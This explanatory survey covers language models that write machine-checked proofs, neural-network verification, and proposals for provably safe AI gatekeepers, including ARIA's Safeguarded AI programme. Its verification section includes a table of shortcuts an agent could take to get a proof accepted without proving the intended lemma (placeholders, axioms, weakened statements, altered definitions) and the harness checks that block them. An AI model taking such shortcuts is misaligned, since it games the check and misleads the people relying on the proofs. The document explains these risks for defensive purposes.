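Huang and colleagues found that the easiest programs to verify, such as compilers and cryptographic routines, have complicated internals but simple inputs and outputs, and interact little with unverified software. Programs that deal constantly with people or other systems are harder to verify. The researchers found no verified graphical interface outside research prototypes, and their list of verified systems contains no desktop applications, healthcare systems or machine learning software.

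## Language models that write the proofs, 2019 to 2026

Few people can write machine-checked proofs, which is one reason verification has been limited to small, stable components. Researchers have been trying to automate the work with machine learning for about a decade. A system from 2019 proved about one theorem in eight. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports a system that proved all 4,257 lemmas it attempted in the core of a library known for difficult proofs.

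*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for F*, the language used to write the HACL* cryptographic library, dates the change to late 2025. Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available at that time inside *coding agents*, programs that let a model read and edit files and run commands. According to the tutorial, agents can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

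How much proof-writing language models reduce the work of verification depends on how much of that work was finding proofs and how much was deciding what to prove.

### The loop between model and checker

Suppose a model has to prove the third lemma about the sorting routine, that inserting *x* into a sorted list gives a sorted list.

1. The model reads the definitions, the statement and the earlier lemmas, and writes a proof. It might choose induction and ask an automatic command to finish each case.
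2. The checker runs the proof one command at a time. The empty list causes no trouble. In the case where *x* goes further in, the command fails, because nothing so far shows that the first element *h* is no larger than everything now behind it.
3. The checker returns the line that failed, an error message and the goal that remains.
4. The model works out the missing fact. By the first lemma, the elements behind *h* are just *x* and the old ones, and *h* is no larger than any of them. The model adds this step and submits the proof again.
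5. The loop ends when the checker accepts the proof or the model runs out of attempts.

Some tools try an automatic solver on a failed proof step before asking the model to try again. Jones and Knottenbelt (2026) describe one for Isabelle in *IsabeLLM*. When a line of the model's proof fails, the tool passes it to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle command that looks for relevant lemmas and calls several solvers. Only the lines that Sledgehammer can't prove go back to the model.

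The kernel rejects any invalid step, no matter who or what wrote it, so nobody has to trust the model or read its proof. But the kernel checks the proof only against the statement in the file. A model could prove the empty-list program correct under the weak sorting specification on its first attempt, and no error message would point out the missing clause.

An agent that can edit the file freely can also get it accepted without proving the intended lemma:

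| Shortcut | Why the checker accepts the file | How to block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave a placeholder, such as Rocq's `Admitted` | Proof assistants let users postpone a proof and carry on | Reject any edit that adds one |
| Add an axiom that states the goal | An axiom needs no proof | Reject new axioms, and list the axioms behind each finished theorem |
| Weaken or delete the lemma | The weaker statement is true, or nothing remains to prove | Compare every lemma with the original |
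| Change a definition that the lemma uses | The lemma has the same wording but means less | Compare the definitions with the originals too |

Kan and colleagues surround their agent with a *harness*, a set of automatic checks that includes several of these. It blocks placeholders and new axioms before an edit takes effect, and after each turn it confirms that no target lemma has disappeared or changed. It also rejects new imports, so a proof can use only the modules that were already available. The harness is part of the trusted computing base, because if it missed a weakened lemma, the kernel would correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement.

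### Partial results before 2026

Early systems learned from human proofs to predict the next command, and a search program tried the predictions. According to results listed by Kan and colleagues, ASTactic proved 12.2% of 13,137 theorems from open-source Rocq projects in 2019, and a year later Proverbot9001 proved 19.4% of 501 theorems from the CompCert compiler. Systems built on large language models proved larger shares in 2024, when PALM proved 40.4% of 10,842 theorems and COPRA proved 48.3% of 118 from CompCert. The test sets differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Most of the theorems concern programs that do only one thing at a time.

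Results on the seL4 kernel depended heavily on the choice of theorems. Selene, a method using GPT-4, proved 27.06% of 340 selected seL4 theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method with GPT-4o proved 5.6% of a broader set. The paper describes Selene's selection as relatively easy, with human proofs of one to five lines.

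### Three studies from 2026

Two of the main studies of 2026 used models small enough for a company to run on its own machines. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these systems, AutoReal, and the other is by He and colleagues. Aria, the system built by Kan and colleagues, uses a much larger commercial model.

| | AutoReal | He and colleagues | Aria |
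| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion parameters), with extra training on seL4 proofs | Mistral (7 billion parameters), with extra training on seL4 proofs | Claude Opus 4.7, with no extra training |
| Method | Writes a whole proof without seeing any errors | Searches for a proof one step at a time | Writes a whole proof and revises it after each error |
| Theorems | One theory from each of the ten parts of the seL4 proofs | Three test sets from the seL4 proofs | The four core modules of Iris |
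| Proved | 341 of 660 (51.67%) | 2,167 (77.6%) | 4,257 of 4,257 |
| Work per theorem | Up to 256 attempts | 139 minutes on average for a successful proof | 5.4 minutes on average |

The percentages are not comparable enough to show a trend. Zhang and colleagues say that even comparing their own result with Selene's 27.06% is difficult, because the two studies chose their theorems differently.

AutoReal was trained on about 200,000 proof steps, each with an explanation of how it changes the remaining goals, so that the model could keep track of the goals without querying Isabelle. A theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted any of 256 attempts. With five attempts instead of 256, the success rate was 37.12%. On the theory about the C code, the system proved 13 of 46 theorems, which was below its average.

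Zhang and colleagues also gave the model a list of the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof of each theorem. On a subset of 105 theorems, the model proved 24 with the extra training alone and 57 when it also had this list. Someone proving a new theorem has no such list and must work out which of thousands of earlier results are relevant.

The system by He and colleagues uses a language model to generate 128 possible next steps at each point in its proof search. Isabelle runs them, and the system tries to repair those that fail, for instance by replacing a nonexistent lemma name with the most similar real one. It then discards goals that duplicate others or have a counterexample, and continues from the most promising of the rest. For a theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model generated 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates, and more than half of the remaining goals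 were false. If the search fails, the system calls Sledgehammer, which by itself proved 40.3% of the test theorems.

Most of its successes were short. It proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines. The human proofs of all the theorems it proved make up 36.2% of the lines in the test sets, less than half the headline percentage. (He and colleagues also count 692 unsolved theorems, which would put the success rate nearer 76% than 77.6%.)

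The paper estimates that its system would save experts 79.8% of their proof-writing effort, based on how much of the beginning of each human proof the system needed before it could finish the rest. But this measure gives a one-line proof the same weight as a long one, and 77.6 of the 79.8 points come from theorems that the system proved without help. Supplying the first half of the human proof raised the success rate only to 79.2%. The share of proof lines, 36.2%, is a better guide to the work saved.

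**Aria** had a harder target: Iris, a Rocq framework for proving properties of programs whose threads run at the same time and share memory. A proof must cover every order in which the threads can act, and Kan and colleagues say a single lemma can take an expert hours or days. Aria gives a lemma to Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and allows up to 30 retries. It stops any command that runs for more than five minutes, because some automatic commands can search forever.

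Aria proved 79.2% of the lemmas at the first attempt. Individual lemmas took up to 28 retries and up to 4.7 hours. The whole run used about 380 hours of model time, or 16 days, and nobody intervened after starting it. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas it attempted from a project that uses Iris to verify parts of Rust's standard library. It proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, where earlier systems had proved only about one in eight.

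The choice of model mattered mainly for long proofs. Kimi K2.6, an open model, proved all 40 lemmas in one file but took about seven times as long as Claude. On other files, it often failed when a proof needed more than about 50 lines, while Claude wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines.

None of the three studies ran a leading coding agent on seL4. He et al. tried Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, without a full agent, on one seL4 theorem with a three-step human proof. The theorem is that swapping two capabilities leaves no reference to a deleted object. Both models failed even after several rounds of error messages, because they misused a proof command specific to seL4 and cited lemmas that do not exist. This is only one theorem, but it suggests Aria's perfect score might not carry over to a project with so many conventions of its own.

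The cost in money is less clear than the running time. Kan et al. used a flat-rate subscription and give no dollar figure. He et al. report a search cost of about $4.10 per theorem with a commercial model. At that price, one attempt at each of the 29,125 seL4 theorems in their dataset would cost about $120,000. The best version with a commercial model proved 52% of a sample of 200 theorems.

### Could the models have remembered the proofs?

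The seL4 and Iris proofs have been public for years, so they may be in the models' training data. A model that reproduces proofs from its training data may do much worse on a new system.

Zhang and colleagues excluded the test theorems from AutoReal's extra training. He and colleagues drew one of their three test sets from parts of the seL4 proofs that they left out of their training data, and their system still proved 67.6% of those theorems. Kan and colleagues cut Aria off from the internet and the project's version history, so the agent could not look up the deleted proofs.

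These precautions don't remove anything a model learned in its original training. All three teams therefore compared the machine proofs with the human ones. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.55% of AutoReal's successful proofs differed from the originals. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the machine and human proofs showed little similarity, and less as proofs got longer. In one case, the human proof is a single command that relies on several specially prepared lemmas. Their system did not use those lemmas and built a 29-step proof using four intermediate claims generated by the model.

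Different wording is only moderate evidence against memorization, because a model could remember the main idea of a proof and write it out differently. For the small models, the results before the extra training are more convincing, because they show that the models could do almost nothing with whatever they had already seen. Mistral proved none of the theorems before that training, even with the search program, and 59.8% after training on other seL4 proofs. The original version of AutoReal's model proved 1 of 105.

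Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to assess, because it needed no extra training. Kan and colleagues tested it on 72 lemmas from parts of Iris that volunteers had not yet translated into Lean, so there were no Lean proofs to copy. Aria proved all 72 in under two hours. But their Rocq proofs were public, and the model may have translated what it remembered of them.

### What people had done before the models started

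All three teams took finished projects and deleted the proofs. People had already chosen the definitions, stated the theorems and divided the argument into lemmas that each follow from earlier ones.

Kan and colleagues' Lean test gives some idea of how much this division helps. At the first attempt, Aria proved 75.5% of the 49 lemmas in the Rocq version and 90.3% of the 72 smaller lemmas into which the Lean version divides the same material. Finding relevant lemmas is also a large part of the work. In a set of He and colleagues' failed searches, about 61% of the errors came from steps that referred to a lemma, command or constant that did not exist.

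The statements in a finished project are also true, whereas many in an unfinished project are false at first, and the engineers learn this when a proof fails. Suppose a model had been asked to prove that every thread in a queue of seL4's original scheduler was able to run. Every attempt would have failed, because that design left waiting threads in their queues. An engineer would have had to notice that the statement was false and then decide whether to weaken it or change the scheduler. The seL4 team changed its two specifications about 500 times during the first refinement proof, often for reasons like this. A test that counts accepted proofs can't measure how well a model would make such decisions.

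Automatic tools can help with the first part. He and colleagues checked 241 failed searches for counterexamples, and in 23 of them their system found a real counterexample to a goal. They think the theorems had probably lost an assumption when they were extracted for the benchmark.

### Proofs that did not exist before

New proofs are better evidence about future projects. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Paraskevopoulou describes one for CertiRocq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. The proof covers a compiler pass that names each intermediate result, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) becomes "let *y* be *g*(*x*), then calculate *f*(*y*)". Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proof code under human guidance. The theorem was new to the model, but the model followed the plan of an existing proof about a similar pass. Experts had taken several months to write that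 earlier proof.

In mathematics, models have themselves divided arguments into smaller steps. *Formal Proof with LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) reports an experiment with 39 sections of a topology text containing 76 definitions and 109 theorems. ChatGPT 5.2 produced a formal outline, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in the next phase. In 19 working days, the experiment produced 78,277 lines of Isabelle with 182 definitions and 693 proved statements, so most of the proved statements were not theorems from the text.

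That is about 4,100 lines a day, while the seL4 team averaged about 15,000 lines per person-year. The comparison exaggerates the difference because models tend to write longer proofs than people do, and because a topology text already explains why its theorems are true, while no such text exists for a new operating system.

AI agents have also built and verified whole programs, including the lean-zip compression library and the security software written in SPARK. In both cases testers then found errors that the proofs did not cover.

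People who work with seL4 are adopting AI agents for the software around the kernel. In the abstracts for the 2026 seL4 Summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 argues that AI is quickly making formal methods easier to adopt. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University describes agents that write system models, contracts and program code and then run the verification. His team also specifies where people must take part, such as in checking the required properties and auditing the results. None of the abstracts reports a machine-written proof about the kernel itself.

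### Which part of the cost is falling

Finding a proof of a true and well-chosen statement has become much easier. Machines can now do this work, and a project can add computers much faster than it can train experts. If the length of proofs still grows with the square of a specification's size, a system ten times as large as seL4 would need about a hundred times as much proof, which machines might be able to write but human authors could not.

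It is harder to estimate how much work models would save on a whole project. The seL4 team spent half a person-year on its specifications and 11 on its two main proofs. These figures don't show that machines could now do nearly all the work, because the 11 years include discovering the kernel's invariants and deciding how to correct mistakes in its design. Nobody recorded how much time that took compared with proving statements that were already right. Kaliszyk's experiment suggests that models can find useful intermediate statements, at least when a textbook guides them.

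Keeping proofs up to date may also become easier. Kan and colleagues call their agent's first drafts correct but "verbose and brittle", and they have a second agent tidy them. Brittle proofs matter less if an agent can replace them when they break. At Aria's speed, a team could redo every proof in Iris's core in about 16 days, if the statements were still the right ones. None of the three 2026 studies tested this by changing a program and asking for repaired proofs.

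Language models have helped least with specifications so far. Kan and colleagues leave writing them to future work. Jones and Knottenbelt used their tool on the theorem that all the longest versions of Bitcoin's transaction record agree except near the end. Their model assumes that honest participants control most of the computing power, that everyone sees the same record at the same time and that the difficulty of adding a block never changes. They chose these simplifications themselves, and a better prover would not make them more realistic.

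Succinct, a company that develops cryptographic software, let Claude work on the trusted base as well as the proofs. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the developers report that the mistakes they found were in the trusted base, not the proofs. They never caught Claude adding an axiom or taking another shortcut, and when a mistake had weakened a theorem, Claude still proved the stronger version inside the proof. The developers now recommend writing the trusted base by hand and using the model only for proofs. This is one team's experience with one model, but it is consistent with the errors in FrodoKEM and libcrux, where people or agents had also written down the wrong requirement.

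Someone therefore still has to review the definitions and the statements of the main theorems, which are much shorter than the proofs. None of these studies measured how long that review takes. In Kaliszyk's experiment, a reviewer would have to compare 182 definitions and the statements of 109 theorems with the textbook, but could leave most of the 78,277 lines to the checker. It is easy to miss mistakes in this kind of review, and Succinct's developers found most of theirs only after they had built a special tool for the audit.

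## What researchers propose to prove about AI systems, 2017 to 2026

Even if machines write the proofs, people have to decide what to prove. For AI systems, researchers have proposed theorems about three quite different things, and people call all three "proving AI safe".

| Subject of the proof | Example of a theorem | What the specification must describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software and hardware around the model | Nothing on this server can send data out except through one filter | A computer |
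| The outputs of the trained network | Changing every pixel of this photograph by up to 1/255 never changes its label | The numbers that go in and come out |
| The system's effects on the world | The chance that this system's actions cause an epidemic is below one in a million | People, germs and whatever else affects the outcome |

None of these theorems implies the others. A model behind a perfect filter can still give dangerous advice to authorized users, and a network whose outputs are provably stable may be consistently wrong. A theorem about effects on the world would be the most valuable, but it would also depend on the software around the model, because a bound on what a system does is no help if an intruder can replace the system.

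CompCert, seL4 and HACMS all dealt with conventional software and hardware, so they are direct evidence about the first row of the table and only indirect evidence about the other two.

### The software and hardware around a model

AI models run on ordinary computers. A model's parameters, the numbers set by training, are stored in files that a thief could copy, and the model acts through programs that pass its outputs to a screen, a network or a machine. Engineers can specify and verify those programs without knowing how the model works inside.

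Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, recommend starting with problems of this kind. Their main example is a proof that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, which they think is quite easy to specify formally. They also want proofs about cryptocurrency systems, encrypted messaging and the controls of critical infrastructure. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, add AI chips that work only in a permitted area, stop working after a set time or can be switched off remotely.

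Verification has worked best on small, stable components like these. But even a rule about who may enter can be hard to get right. Tokeneer's old settings file, for example, let people in after hours. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that the lock opens only for the correct code would have been valid but would not have protected against an unauthorised launch.

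### Bounds on a network's outputs

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by its parameters, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The function is often the ReLU, max(0, *z*), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. *Neural-network verification* means proving that the outputs stay within stated bounds for every input in a stated set.

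Take a network with one input *x*, two neurons *a* and *b*, and one output *y*:

> *a* = max(0, *x*)
>
> *b* = max(0, −*x*)
>
> *y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The network meets this requirement because it computes the absolute value of *x*, which is at most 1 in that range. But a verification tool has to prove this without using such a simple description of the network, because nobody has one for a network with thousands of neurons.

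The simplest method is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If *x* is between −1 and 1, then *a* and *b* are each between 0 and 1, so *y* is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement. The output could reach 2 only if *a* and *b* were both 1, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once. The method can't rule this out because it treats the two neurons as independent.

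Straight lines keep track of the connection. When *x* is between −1 and 1, *a* is never above (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Therefore

> *y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1

which proves the requirement.

In larger networks the lines are also often too loose, so the tool splits the problem into cases. In this example, if *x* is at least 0, then *b* is 0 and *y* equals *a*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, then *a* is 0 and *y* equals *b*, which is also at most 1. Once the tool has fixed the sign of every neuron's total, only linear equations remain, which computers solve easily. But each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided neurons can have up to 2^300 cases.

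### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

In 2017, proving properties of neural networks was practical only for tiny networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 networks with 300 neurons each, while other specialised tools could handle only a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The 45 networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network takes in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and either reports no conflict or advises a turn.

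Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It temporarily lets some of the ReLU equations be false, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only if the repairs don't work. In practice it could ignore many of the neurons. If no input breaks the property, the search ends with a proof. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

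Researchers proved, for example, that a set of neural networks advising aircraft on how to avoid collisions always output "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. These theorems cover the networks' advice, but whether the aircraft miss each other also depends on sensor accuracy and on how both aircraft move.

The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, three tools settled all 186 questions about the same networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found inputs that violated it in the other 47.

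### How large a network can be verified

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The share is high partly because people who propose problems choose or simplify networks so that the tools have some chance of settling them.

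The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of these problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone controller | 275 | The simulated drone is stable within a region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | about 4,000 | Every point near a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | The advice is right for stated ranges of inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
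| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has over a thousand times as many parameters, at 175 billion. The companies behind today's leading models mostly don't publish the models' sizes.

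The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, though, just as the number of lines is for ordinary programs. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGGNet16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but left more than a third of the properties of the vision transformers unresolved. The vision transformers matter more for this comparison because leading language models are transformers too. GPT-3 has over two million times as many parameters as these networks. Their designers had already cut them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component to make verification easier, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

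Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for caution because ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other problems. The proposers had also removed most transformer problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported success would rarely have lost points.

Training a network for robustness helps, but only to a degree. One such network classified 57% of test images correctly. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, the tool α,β-CROWN could prove for 35% of the test images that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel would alter the correct answer. With changes limited to 2/255, the figures for a similar network were 84% and 66%.

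Of these examples, the sentence filters come closest to language models. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, which the small filter then classifies. To write the specification, the researchers generated misspellings and paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their numerical versions, and required the filter to classify every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes. Some of these may be harmless, because a box also contains points that match no real sentence. Even when a proof succeeds, a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof covers only the filter, not the language model that supplies its input.

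Users must also trust these tools more than they would trust a proof assistant, whose small kernel rechecks every step. In the competition, a tool simply reports that a property holds. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including one by α,β-CROWN. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. (The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no such errors. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with the model Claude Opus 4.8.)

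Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Close to the limit set by a property, a counterexample can be valid when one program runs the network and invalid when another does.

### From outputs to outcomes

The properties in the table are limited mainly by what people can specify. It is easier to express "the label stays the same" in numbers than "the advice does no harm", because harm happens after the output has left the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a model of the world, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, although people often care about the effects of those outputs.

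The drone controller in the competition is a simple example of such a model. Its specification covers the drone's motion as well as the controller's signals, so the researchers needed a description of how a drone moves. They trained a second small network to approximate the equations of motion and verified the two networks together. The resulting theorem is about the approximated drone, and how well it predicts a real drone's behaviour depends on how accurate the approximation is, which no verification tool can check.

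### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, extend this idea to artificial intelligence more capable than people. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation. People therefore wouldn't need to trust the AI or understand how it works. They could require a proof of safety for each program it writes or action it recommends, and accept only those whose proofs pass a simple checker.

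Their plan has three steps:

1. Use AI to discover useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. Have AI rewrite the results as *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification.
3. Establish a worldwide standard for hardware that refuses to run anything without such a proof.

They consider neural networks far too messy to verify, so the deployed software would generally be ordinary code. Other AI tools would produce that code by extracting what a neural network had learned. This avoids the limits on network size, but it assumes that someone can extract the abilities of a large language model in readable form. They expect progress in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks work internally, to make this possible.

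The hardware would enforce *provable contracts*, rules that a device checks before it acts. In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the plan, the design software would produce only what is provably safe for humans, computer chips would run only certified software, the DNA machine would not start and the drones would not fly.

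These refusals depend on very different theorems. Whether a chip runs a program without a valid certificate is a precise question about conventional hardware and software, but showing that a molecule is "provably safe for humans" means proving something about biology. The two authors recognize that such requirements are difficult and recommend starting with easier ones. They want people to write the specifications with help from AI, and AI to write the code and the proofs.

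In 2023, proponents of provable AI safety predicted that AI would soon be able to prove the theorems. Results from 2026 largely confirm this for theorems that people have already stated well, but they don't show that anyone can state the needed theorems about biology.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues is more specific about how to reason about the world. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, as well as two of the best-known researchers in AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They use *guaranteed safe AI* as a name for a family of proposals with three parts:

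- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** checks that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

The guarantee may be an absolute proof or a limit on the probability of failure. Writing *M* for a world model and *δ* for the highest acceptable risk, one form of the guarantee is:

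> For every *M* under consideration, the probability in *M* that the system violates the specification is at most *δ*.

There may be several world models because nobody knows exactly how the world works. A precise and readable model of a person seems out of reach, so the paper suggests that the world model should instead list a range of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should check them all. The seL4 proof treated user programs in the same way. A longer list makes the theorem safer, but it also makes it harder to prove that any useful action is acceptable.

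Dalrymple and colleagues prefer modelling the world to analysing the AI because they expect the world model to be simpler in many cases. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. This approach lets the AI remain a black box, as long as each output has to pass the verifier. Many researchers call a system that does this checking a *gatekeeper*. The paper also recommends monitoring the AI while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if events start to contradict the model, since a self-driving car, for example, can't simply turn off its controller in traffic.

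"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each part of its framework by how much safety it would provide. On the verifier's scale of 0 to 10, ordinary tests and automated attacks score no more than 5. The paper calls for at least 8, which requires a known limit on what the verifier has not yet covered after running for a finite time.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and the paper gives a simple formula for the loss. Suppose that someone has proved a system safe for *n* steps, and that the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least

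> (1 − *ε*)^*n*

If the model is wrong once in a thousand steps, the guarantee after 1,000 steps (about 17 minutes at one step per second) is only about 37%. A 99.9% guarantee over the same period requires a model that is wrong only about once in a million steps. A real system may well do better than this lower limit, because an error in the model need not cause harm. But the formula shows how accurate a model must be before a proof about it gives a strong guarantee over long periods, and someone would have to estimate *ε* from evidence, not by proof.

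### An order for DNA

One of the paper's examples is a system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make for its customers. The paper outlines the system only briefly and doesn't give a value for the acceptable risk, so the numbers below are illustrations.

The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens, poisons or other harmful substances, and to accept those that are good for human health. Without the second requirement, a system could meet the specification by rejecting every order. Someone also has to decide how much risk to allow, and the paper suggests that society should ideally settle this by collective deliberation. The limit might be, for example, one chance in a million of serious harm per order.

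**The world model** must relate a molecule's structure to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that must be learned from observation. Several models may therefore fit the evidence. Suppose three such models put the risk for one order at 1 in 10 million, 1 in 5 million and 1 in 100,000.

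The verifier must reject this order because the risk has to stay within the limit in every model, and it exceeds the limit in the third. If further experiments ruled out the third model, the verifier could accept the same order. The verifier checks only whether there is a valid proof that the risk is low enough, so it doesn't need information about how the AI system evaluated the sequence.

The framework also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. A customer might order harmless fragments from several laboratories and join them into a virus at home. If the model treats each order separately, even a flawless proof would not rule this out.

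The paper also mentions a more modest version, a DNA machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If these are on a fixed list, the theorem is only that the machine never produces a sequence that matches an entry. This is a theorem about conventional software and hardware, much like HACMS's geofence, and biology matters only in choosing the list. Engineers could attempt the proof with existing methods. But such a machine would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list, which the full version is supposed to prevent.

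### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

David "davidad" Dalrymple also started the largest effort to put these ideas into practice. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's original plan had three parts. Researchers would develop mathematical languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A single non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop machine learning that could use these tools. Other teams would apply the resulting gatekeeper to real problems such as running energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped that a few profitable applications with mathematical guarantees would persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

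ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon acquire most of the abilities the money was meant to develop. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have found no team worth funding. ARIA decided to cancel after its chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

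According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency then decided not to go ahead with a second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, and to concentrate on cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that companies might not make the riskiest AI models openly available, so a gatekeeper could become the normal way to use them. ARIA considers that assumption disproved. Existing projects continued to their planned end. In one, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their work.

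Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 revision of the thesis, moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with software that attackers can't easily break into.

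Ammann cites HACMS, in which a red team failed to take control of a helicopter running seL4, as evidence that this can work. Kathleen Fisher, HACMS's founding manager, is now ARIA's chief executive. Ammann notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI to change that. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would protect the connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once ran on dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

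HACMS is a much better precedent for ARIA's new plan than for its old one. It tested whether verified software could keep attackers out of a machine, which is what a firewall has to do, but not whether anyone could build an accurate world model or bound an AI system's effects. ARIA changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment, and it stopped the machine-learning part before any team had tried to build what it had planned, so the change is not evidence that gatekeepers can't work.

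The programme's mathematics still covers effects on the world. Its tools are supposed to express specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. They should also support *certificates*, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For a controller that keeps a power grid stable, AI might search for a quantity that always decreases as the grid returns to normal. A small trusted program would then only have to confirm that the quantity always decreases. Ammann hopes to move from software to physical systems such as power grids as the tools improve.

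She also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. The programme funds research to help people write and audit them.

A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 sought two kinds of team, one to build and verify security-critical software and one to attack it. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the successful applicants will be announced in the coming months and opens a further call for builders, with no fixed deadline. The builders are to work in eight-week cycles, use AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical, and state which attacks each proof covers and which assumptions it rests on. A separate red team will then try to break what they have built, as in HACMS.

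## The dispute over what the record shows for AI

ARIA's new plan concentrates on software, where verification has its longest record. Critics of guaranteed safe AI had already argued that strong guarantees would not extend much beyond software. They accept that proofs about software work, but doubt that projects such as seL4 give any reason to expect similar proofs about a trained network or about an AI system's effects on people.

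### Guarantees about the physical world

Andrew Dickson published a detailed case against the proposals in 2024. He argues that a proof is about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. Anything a theorem predicts about a real drone is therefore only an estimate.

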